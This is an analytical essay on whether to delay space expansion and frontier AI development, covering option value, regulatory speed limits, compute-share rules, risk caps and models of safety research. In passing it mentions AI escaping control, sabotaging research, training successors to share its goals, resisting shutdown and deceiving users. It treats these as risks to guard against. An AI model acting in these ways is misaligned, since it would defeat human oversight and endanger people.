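### Disasters that could start anywhere

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone looks for disasters that could destroy a civilisation of any size. One of his examples is self-copying machines that hunt down life. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. A second planet offers no protection against vacuum decay, and each settlement is another place where someone might cause it.

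Suppose that each of n settlements has an independent chance p of starting such a disaster in a given century. As with risks that build up over the years, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one starts it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the result is 0.1 percent for a thousand settlements and 63 percent for a million.

In a comment on Stone's essay, Ord combined this danger with the protection that extra planets provide. In his example, each planet also has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying only itself, and survivors elsewhere can resettle it. The table shows the results of his example for different numbers of planets.

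| Settled planets | Chance that all destroy themselves | Chance that one destroys everything | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's example, the risk of losing everything is lowest with six planets and returns to the single-planet level at about 105,000. He chose the probabilities arbitrarily. If each settlement instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything, three planets would be safest, and about 105 would be as dangerous as one.

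Even a very risky expansion could be worthwhile on the impersonal view. In Ord's example, a civilisation on one planet lasts 1,000 years on average. One with a million planets lasts about 160 years, but it holds so many more people that far more lives are lived in total. Once these shared disasters are the main danger, the expected amount of life is roughly proportional to 1/p, so halving p doubles it. Stone's argument is therefore a better reason to prepare for expansion than to give it up.

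In this example, spending a thousand years preparing on a single planet would carry a 65 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with less than 0.01 percent on six planets. The best plan would be to settle a handful of worlds and then stop until people had made the shared disasters much less likely. But this assumes that each planet's own disasters would not spread to the others, which may not be true of disasters caused by AI.

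Nobody knows whether most of the disasters Stone describes are possible. He gives vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being possible. Lukas Finnveden, one of several readers who disputed the essay, objected that the survey behind this figure had asked whether vacuum decay could happen in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered with a good counterexample, a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can describe such a black hole, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Stone later explained that by "probably" in his title he meant just over 50 percent.

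Another reader suggested that settlers could escape by spreading out at nearly the speed of light. This would work against anything slower, such as killer machines travelling at half that speed, but vacuum decay would eventually catch the settlers. Ships that had left a century earlier at 99 percent of the speed of light would stay ahead of it for 9,900 years, but only if they never stopped to settle a planet. The expansion of space would also carry settlements in distant galaxies out of each other's reach, though only after billions of years.

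Ord would prefer to make most settlements unable to cause such a disaster. Their inhabitants might live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds that keep them from affecting anything outside. He also thinks the danger grows more with the number of independent governments than with the number of people, because a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens.

### What the first arrivals could fix in place

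If Ćirković is right that defenders would nearly always win, expansion carries a different danger, because whoever reached a star first could keep it and whatever rules they brought. Aviel Parrack, another of Stone's readers, notes that outsiders might then be unable to rescue the victims of a settlement that practised torture. This would be lock-in, meaning a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to change.

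Self-copying probes could cause lock-in faster than settlers could. A probe would land on an asteroid, build copies of itself from the material there and send them onwards. If the number of probes doubled at each stage, 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion, or about one for every star in the Milky Way by a low estimate. The probes would be hard to call back. If one left at 90 percent of the speed of light and a second followed ten years later at 99 percent, the second would need a century to catch up and would travel 99 light years. A radio signal would catch up slightly sooner, but it would help only if the designers had built the probe to respond to it.

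Stone points out that launching a slow ship with people aboard is less final, because a faster ship launched later could overtake it. At 1 percent of the speed of light, the trip to Proxima Centauri takes 420 years. A ship ten times as fast could leave 370 years later and still arrive first.

Lock-in could also begin inside the Solar System. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured even a small share of it could become far more powerful than everyone else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI may soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so they want governments to agree on rules for space before this happens. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries to claim territory there, but its drafters did not have self-replicating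 factories in mind. Countries may also find it easier to agree on sharing while none of them knows who will be ahead.

The pace of AI therefore affects how long people have to write these rules. Stone cites a forecast from the website Metaculus that gives 2248 as the median date for the first interstellar mission carrying people. If AI made all the relevant progress ten times faster, those two centuries or so of work would take little more than twenty years. Slower AI development would leave more time for negotiation, regardless of its effect on AI safety.

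Rules for space can't make up for a failure to control AI, because an escaped AI could launch its own probes and ignore any treaty. Gottlieb, arguing against Deudney, expects superintelligence to arrive before space settlement or alongside it, so colonies are unlikely to be what removes the restraints on it. Finnveden is more hopeful, because he thinks interstellar expansion is difficult enough that very capable AI will come first and have plenty of time to find solutions. Another reader proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Both ideas depend on solving alignment first, which is a reason to prioritize that work over interstellar expansion.

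### A long reflection and its enforcers

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then spend as long as it needs deciding what kind of future it wants, a period he calls the long reflection. Ordinary life would continue, but people would avoid steps they couldn't undo, such as sending out self-copying probes. Many societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people today are probably making moral mistakes they don't recognise either. Rapid expansion could spread those mistakes across the galaxy. Even a thousand years of thought would take up only a tiny part of a very long future, and people could still expand afterwards.

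Waiting would require someone to stop people from leaving early. If many groups can launch probes, one impatient group is enough to end the reflection for everyone. According to Stone, an authority that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters would have to know every way of causing one, observe all relevant activity, be able to stop anyone, and spread at least as fast as the settlers. Nobody could be allowed to evade or overthrow it. Stone admits that some of these requirements amount to a description of God, and that his proposal has "very authoritarian vibes". If such an authority adopted bad values, it could impose them permanently, which is what the long reflection was meant to prevent.

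Ćirković finds this part of Torres's argument repugnant. People on Earth will also modify themselves and develop new beliefs, and they can attack one another far more easily than settlers around distant stars could. If diversity leads to war, that would also justify suppressing it on Earth. He thinks the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could reply that a common authority would only need to keep the peace, but an authority strong enough to do that between stars would be hard to limit to that task.

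A rule that covered only interstellar launches would need a much weaker enforcer. Accelerating a single kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about what a large power station produces in five days. Nobody could do that secretly today. It would be much easier to hide once many companies had solar power stations and factories across the Solar System, so the rule would have to be in place before then.

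Kovic (2021) also wants governance to come first but isn't sure it will arrive in time, because governments have made almost no progress on it in recent decades. If they never agreed, a delay could become permanent, which Ćirković considers a very real risk. By his asteroid estimate, a thousand-year wait would add only about a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal impact, but people who stayed on Earth for the billion years or so that it will remain habitable would face about ten such impacts. Governments could reduce the risk of a permanent delay by agreeing to a ban that expired unless they renewed it, although impatient groups could then prepare for the expiry date.

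Ćirković adds that people who stayed at home would leave the galaxy to any other intelligent species. If Torres is right that spacefaring civilisations fight, Earth would then be an easy target. Torres avoids this problem by assuming that no other species can settle the universe. If that assumption is wrong, a delay of a few centuries would still make little difference, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

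### What could go ahead now

Ćirković complains that Torres treats a base on Mars and a war between galaxies as parts of the same problem. The table lists some of the activities separately. Its last two columns are rough judgements.

| Activity | Time for a signal from Earth | Could Earth still stop it? | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Moon base that needs supplies | About 1 second | Yes, by ending the supplies | Almost none |
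| Moving large asteroids | Minutes to hours | Partly, with monitoring | Someone could use one as a weapon |
| A self-sufficient city on Mars | Up to about 20 minutes | Only with difficulty | Its relationship with Earth should be settled first |
| A slow crewed ship to the nearest star | Up to 4.2 years | Perhaps, with a faster ship | Its descendants would be beyond any common government |
| Fast self-copying probes | Years, then millennia | Almost certainly not | They could fix the rules for the whole galaxy |

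The Mars city is the hardest case. As Stone remembers it, Deudney regards a self-sustaining Mars colony as the point of no return, because its people would grow apart from Earth and act as they pleased. The same independence would let the colony survive a disaster on Earth, so full protection would require accepting some loss of control. But a million settlers would take decades to arrive and would depend on Earth for most of that time, so negotiators could agree on the city's rights and obligations while both sides needed each other.

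When pressed, Gottlieb says that people should colonise space, though he isn't especially confident. He adds that the case for colonising space doesn't require starting now, and that it may be better to wait until people are wiser or the technology is cheaper. Waiting is easy to recommend for self-copying interstellar probes, since nobody can build one yet and a ban would take nothing away from any company or government.

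## How irreversible outcomes change the decision

Waiting is harder when a technology would bring benefits now and is probably safe. Two papers from 1974 showed that waiting can still be the better choice if people can't undo the step and will know more later.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the value of a project and justify restricting it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It found that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Planners who wait can still build the road next year, whereas the forest can't be recovered once the road is built. Their calculation leaves out the value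 of keeping that choice open, which is called option value.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but does damage of 60 in the second. If people adopt it now and can never withdraw it, its expected value is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 10 + 8 − 12 = 6.

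This is positive, so adoption passes a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose research will reveal by the end of the first period whether the technology is safe, even if nobody uses it. People who wait give up the first 10 and then adopt the technology only if it is safe. This is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so waiting is better than adopting immediately.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Adopt now | Wait | Better choice |
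|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption is irreversible and research reveals the truth | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| People can withdraw the technology | 18 | 8 | Adopt |
| Only use reveals the truth | 6 | 0 | Adopt |
| The first-period benefit is 15 | 11 | 8 | Adopt |

If people can withdraw the technology, they gain 10 in the first period and keep using it only if it is safe, which adds 8. If people can learn whether it is safe only by using it, those who wait know no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting it in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so they never adopt it, and waiting is worth 0.

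Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) gives a rule that explains the first and last rows. People should adopt the technology at once if its first-period benefit is larger than the expected irreversible loss, which is 12 here, so a benefit of 15 is large enough and 10 is not. The second-period benefit of 8 from a safe technology doesn't affect the choice because people get it either way. The irreversible loss is therefore weighed against the benefits, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility rules a project out.

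*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two amounts that economists call "option value". One is the value of the new knowledge to someone who has already decided to wait. In the first row this is 8, because waiting would be worth nothing without the knowledge. The other is the gain from being able to wait instead of having to choose now or never, which is 2. Citing the 8 as the gain from a pause would exaggerate it fourfold.

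The value of waiting also depends on how good the research is. If it detects a harmful technology with probability q, and people adopt whenever it finds nothing, waiting is worth 8 − 12 × (1 − q). This is more than the 6 from adopting immediately only if q is above 83 percent. Partial reversibility also weakens the case for waiting. If there is a probability η that people can't withdraw the technology, adopting it immediately is worth 18 − 12η, and waiting is better only if η is above 83 percent. But the worse the possible damage, the surer people must be that they could withdraw the technology. If the damage were 600 instead of 60, waiting would be better whenever η was above about 8 percent.

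The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the project. Later economists found apparent exceptions when the amount invested can vary. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice.

### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the first row's reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the industries using it can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power, since people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. People learn about the risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster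 makes one seem less likely.

In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times the value of what they produce. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

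The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and expand slowly at first. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. A better technology should spread more slowly partly because its potential damage also grows faster. Also, when growth is close to the discount rate, so much of the technology's value lies in the distant future that a short delay loses little of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, a better technology should spread faster.

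These waits are long partly because the illustration assumes that the new technology is at first no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by ignoring it. By the paper's formula, the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If the new technology were already 20 percent better at the start, the first industries should switch after about 3 years and the last after about 35. This second assumption seems closer to reality, since AI is already useful in many jobs.

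The model covers using a technology, not inventing it, and the economy keeps running even after the worst disaster it allows. It therefore describes disinformation or mass unemployment better than extinction. But it does give a clear reason for regulation: companies that pay for only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use at a different rate in each industry. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous industries for a time and let the others decide when to adopt it.

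### When knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance that a regulator notices equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. This assumption favours rapid adoption if people can withdraw the technology later.

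Adopting a technology can even be worthwhile when it looks bad on present knowledge. Suppose that in the worked example a harmful technology did its damage of 60 in the first period too. The expected result of the first period would be 8 − 12 = −4. But people would then know whether the technology was safe and keep it only if it was, which adds an expected 8, so the expected total from adopting is 4.

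If adoption is irreversible, the right response depends on what people would have done without the chance to learn. People who would have adopted the technology everywhere may do better to hold some of it back, while those who would have rejected it may do better to try it on a limited scale.

In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann raised the separate question of how much people must use a technology before they learn anything. Suppose people adopt the irreversible technology in a tenth of the economy. If this trial always reveals the truth, it is worth 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8, almost as much as waiting for research. But if the chance of noticing harm equals the share of the economy involved, the trial will miss a real danger nine times out of ten. Finding no harm would then be too weak as evidence to justify expanding use, and the trial would be worth only 0.6.

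Fisher and Hanemann distinguish uncertainty that can be resolved only by going ahead from uncertainty that research can resolve first. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medical uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. AI involves both kinds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can write malicious software, but they can't learn there what happens to education when every pupil has a chatbot. Gans notes that such systems might discourage students at first and later give them better, more personal teaching.

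Learning from use is a poor plan for a danger that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. It could help only if smaller failures gave a warning first. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where it is reasonable to expect such warnings. Adoption is also the better choice in the third row of the table only because the expected value is positive. If the damage were more than 90 instead of 60, refusing the technology would be better than using it in ignorance.

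### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company gains more than society if the technology is good, or loses less if the technology is bad. It may also know things the regulator doesn't, and the regulator isn't sure how the company weighs gains against losses.

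The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In the model, no tax or other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, across everything the company might know and however biased it might be.

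The cap works because a company that is more eager than society will usually go right up to it, which gives the regulator the outcome it would have chosen. If such a company stops earlier, it must see a good reason for caution, and society would want to be cautious too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a limited number of sizes, this is the only rule that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace. The rule therefore works even if nobody trusts the regulator's promises.

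The guarantee protects society against the company's bias, but a regulator that badly underestimates the danger will still set the cap too high. The result also fails if companies are more cautious than society, because a cap can't make them go faster. They might, for example, fear lawsuits over a useful medicine.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4 now looks premature. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a lot. The point about learning is a good one, since it suggests that some knowledge comes only from building. The lack of harm is a weaker argument, because waiting can be the right choice even when the technology turns out to be safe. In the first row of the worked example, waiting is right although the technology turns out to be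 safe four times out of five, and each of those times people will regret the lost benefit.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that makes all such rules hard to apply. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

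Gans describes the same trap for AI. By the time a harm becomes clear, the dominant design may be so far ahead that no safer alternative is ready. He cites research showing that military needs shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that alternatives which might have been safer or more efficient lost out. He proposes funding research on several kinds of AI at once, including unfashionable ones.

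Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies they can still correct later. In the worked example, if people can't withdraw the technology, their best choice is to wait, which is worth 8. Adopting it is worth 18 if they can withdraw it, so the ability to withdraw is worth 10, five times what they gain from waiting. A hospital has this kind of protection if it keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI system. Keeping those staff would not protect against a system that could prevent people from switching it off.

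### The precautionary principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version of the precautionary principle fits the economic models well. A stronger version forbids a new activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe. The 2023 letter came close to this stronger version by asking developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable.

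The strong version recommends waiting in every row of the worked example. Waiting is correct in the first row, but it loses 10 when people could have withdrawn the technology, 6 when people can learn the truth only by using the technology, and 3 when the early benefit is large. Critics of the strong version also object that refusing a technology can be dangerous. A rule against any action that might lead to disaster would forbid both building an AI that might escape control and blocking an AI that might stop a pandemic.

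Defenders can answer that nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a precise calculation may give false confidence. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the most dangerous systems, but a much weaker reason to put it on everyone who wants to use AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. He distinguishes two more useful meanings of the word. A step may be irreversible because it takes away future choices, which is what option value measures, or because it destroys something unique and irreplaceable.

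### What delay makes permanent

Under Sunstein's distinction, each death that occurs while people wait is irreversible in the second sense, but society can still adopt AI afterwards. In the worked example, preventing these deaths is part of the first-period benefit that people give up by waiting. Including it can make that benefit large enough to justify adopting at once, as in the last row, but it doesn't give early adoption any option value.

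A permanent ban takes away future choices. If a pause has a probability r of never ending, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − r), and it stops being the better choice once r is above 25 percent. Permanent stagnation would be even worse if other dangers continued.

Spending can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of fishing boats, which have only one use, and notes that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A government that closed its AI laboratories might find a few years later that the researchers had left and the equipment was obsolete. It would therefore be safer to pause the training of stronger models and keep existing teams working on testing.

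### Which failures are final

Most failures of today's AI leave room for correction. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restore the previous version within hours. Dependence on the model may be harder to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots were harming students' learning. Undoing that dependence would be expensive, but a determined government could probably do it.

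Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is irreversible because anyone can keep a copy, but the resulting harm may still be repairable. If criminals use the model to find security flaws, programmers can fix them, whereas nobody could recall an engineered virus that the model had helped someone release. Developers can reverse the training of a model by deleting every copy, unless someone has stolen it or it has copied itself elsewhere.

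Human extinction is irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses, and an AI takeover that people could never overturn would come close. For a system that could cause either, the first row of the table applies if research can reliably reveal the danger in advance, as in Bostrom's model with repeated safety tests. If research can't reveal the danger, waiting longer has no option value, and people have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up the system.

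Early space settlement has few irreversible effects on anyone except the settlers. The dangers of independent cities and self-copying probes come later. The best case for delaying an early landing may be scientific. People who land on Mars will bring microbes, and if those spread, scientists might never be able to tell whether the planet had native life. Engineers can clean robots far more thoroughly than human bodies, so robots can look for native life first. Keeping settlers away from the most promising sites until that search is done would hardly delay settlement, since nobody is ready to go.

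## Whether more time would make AI safer

Slowing AI lowers the risk, instead of just postponing it, only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay written in a personal capacity by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, starts from the observation that "Safety progress takes time". That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that more time would produce more safety, or enough to justify the delay.

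### Four ways to slow development

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests four ways for the US government to slow the country's leading AI companies. The simplest, which the group treats as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, so existing products would keep running. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run models more cheaply.

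Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both. Companies would therefore have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to improve its models would give its competitors work it had paid for. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant. The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

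A third approach would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The last option is to cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. A company that could show its methods were safe could go faster, and one that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it.

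The group illustrates the cap with the period between AI becoming able to do all software engineering and AI outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the risk falls to about 40 percent. This roughly matches the total for three companies that each carry a 1 percent risk per month, which is about 42 percent over 18 months. But if the cap stretched the period to 30 months, it would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so a monthly limit needs to become stricter as development slows. Even 1 percent a month is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

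In August the group thought a well-run risk cap was the best of the four, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. By December it preferred limits on the computing power companies use for research, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

A delay can gain more time than its announced length, or far less. Lifland considers a rule that companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Using his group's forecasting model, he estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are middle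 estimates from very wide ranges.

IFP suggests slowing down only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then move resources from the riskiest work to spreading existing AI more widely or to research that makes further automation safer.

### How productive safety research would have to be

Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both the monthly risk and the total delay. The limit on delay is there because a foreign rival might overtake a country that waited too long. In his model,

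hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both risks here are monthly rates. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate of every later model.

Gan bases his scenario on the AI Futures Project's figures. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. The limit on the hazard rate is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which means halving it about 5.8 times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months (slightly more than the rounded figures give).

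Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the companies can delay it by at most 12, so they have 30 months. If safety productivity were half the assumed value, the minimum time for safety work would double from 17.2 to 34.4 months, and the companies could not keep both promises. Safety work alone would fill the 30 months if productivity were 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed value. The actual break-even point is higher, because the companies also need resources to develop the final model.

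Gan's solution is for companies to put all their computing power into safety research for a year, then repeat their original development path. Their computing power doubles every six months, so they have four times as much by the end of the year. Capability research originally used half of the total, and that same amount is now one-eighth. The companies can therefore develop each model exactly a year later than originally planned and use the other seven-eighths for safety.

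This plan works if safety productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If a regulator could count on the full assumed value, a cheaper plan would also work.

| Safety productivity the regulator can count on | Can both promises hold? | Value of services lost over five years | Risk that remains |
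|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety work first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety work first | 4.1% | 8% |

The 13 percent figure understates the sacrifice the first plan requires. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because the services would be so much more valuable afterwards. Companies with no revenue for that long would also have trouble buying the chips that Gan's plan depends on, though he assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the rules are.

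As Gan says, the inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The most important one is safety productivity. He takes the AI Futures Project's opinion that careful regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treats this as the effect of a one-year pause, and works out how fast safety research must then progress. He calculates that a month of research at the usual level, 5 percent of computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because this figure is derived from an opinion about how much risk can be reduced, the model can't be evidence that safety research works this well.

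A less hopeful opinion would change the conclusion. If a careful year cut the risk only from 75 to 60 percent, Gan's formulas with the same monthly limit would require at least 32 months of safety research. Only 30 are available, so no rule could meet both requirements.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm by adding to the state risk. In the scenario, if minimum shares of computing power took up the whole year of delay, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points. If a restriction on the models used for AI research took up the year instead, the chance would rise by 16.8 points, because the restriction adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

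The year of delay is also an estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. The longer figure is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. If the US could delay by only six months, the minimum safety productivity in Gan's scenario would rise from 0.57 to 0.72.

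### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some people think that slowing AI would slow safety research by about as much. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out this argument. On this view, researchers need to study powerful systems because results from weak ones may not carry over. They also hope to use capable AI to help with the research, and a slowdown would delay that help.

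Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used to doubt that a pause would help much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the question for supporters of a pause was always what they would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). An older essay, *We’re not ready*, argued that people could already learn a huge amount from the models of its time.

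Even if safety research depends on stronger models, it can benefit from a slowdown as long as researchers have a backlog of problems to study in the models they already have. Suppose that each new model reveals ten safety problems and that researchers can solve one a month. If a new model arrives every six months, four more problems go unsolved each time. If one arrives every ten months, researchers keep up. A longer gap doesn't help, because they then have no problems left to study until the next model arrives.

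Safety research's dependence on stronger models does affect when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would save most of the extra time for late in development, when AI could do more of the safety research. Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause later rests on the same idea. In Gan's scenario, an immediate pause is best if research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, a one-year pause is best started after about nine months. But waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 percent to 27.

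In this scenario, starting a pause too late is a worse mistake than starting one too early, because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the model already in use is very dangerous by then and little development remains to benefit from what is learned during the pause.

Some research may also have to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such work. If it does, adding chips, researchers or a single year would help little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though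 he opposes a complete halt. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, which is a great reduction, but few people would call 8 percent very small.

### A jump after the pause

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause and could use them all when it ended. In Gan's scenario, a year's growth quadruples the computing power available for research, which doubles the speed of progress. By his formulas, a one-year pause at the start would delay the final model by only about five months, because development after the pause would take about 11 months instead of 18.

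*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) describes a similar build-up when progress stalls for technical or economic reasons. Chips keep getting cheaper, and the supply of energy and skilled people keeps growing, so AI may advance rapidly once the obstacle is gone. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries most about international agreements, which might last for years and then collapse.

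Letting customers use the chips during a pause doesn't solve the problem, because the companies still own them afterwards. Limiting the speed of the restart would work better, and Gan's plan does this by giving capability research only as much computing power as it would have had without the pause. But the limit must stay in force after the pause ends, when companies will be most eager to catch up.

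Gan also finds that a fast restart might reduce the risk. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because after the pause companies move more quickly through the stages when dangerous models are in use. This result assumes that a given advance in capability carries the same transition risk at any speed, and it can reverse if haste makes each advance more dangerous.

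### What research has achieved so far

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from using AI to do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten known faults, including deceiving users, flattering them, and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules). The best methods significantly reduced the faults without much loss of general ability. They also worked on a test the systems had not used during development, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

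Gan's plan depends on early research to protect later models, so success on larger models matters. If half the knowledge became useless along the way, the plan would require higher safety productivity than assumed. But a model 4.7 times larger is still a small step towards superintelligence.

Other researchers are automating more of the process. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly looks for a model's weaknesses and develops safety training for them. It keeps a change only if it passes a fixed check, which is meant to stop gains on one measure from causing losses on another. If such methods keep working, better AI will make safety research more productive. That would support the claim that safety depends on progress, but it would also make a pause more valuable once good automated researchers existed.

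These results don't show how much a month of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often a model lies on a standard test, but halving that rate may cut the risk of a takeover by much more or much less than half. The tests also cover only faults that people already know how to measure, and the most dangerous fault may not be among them.

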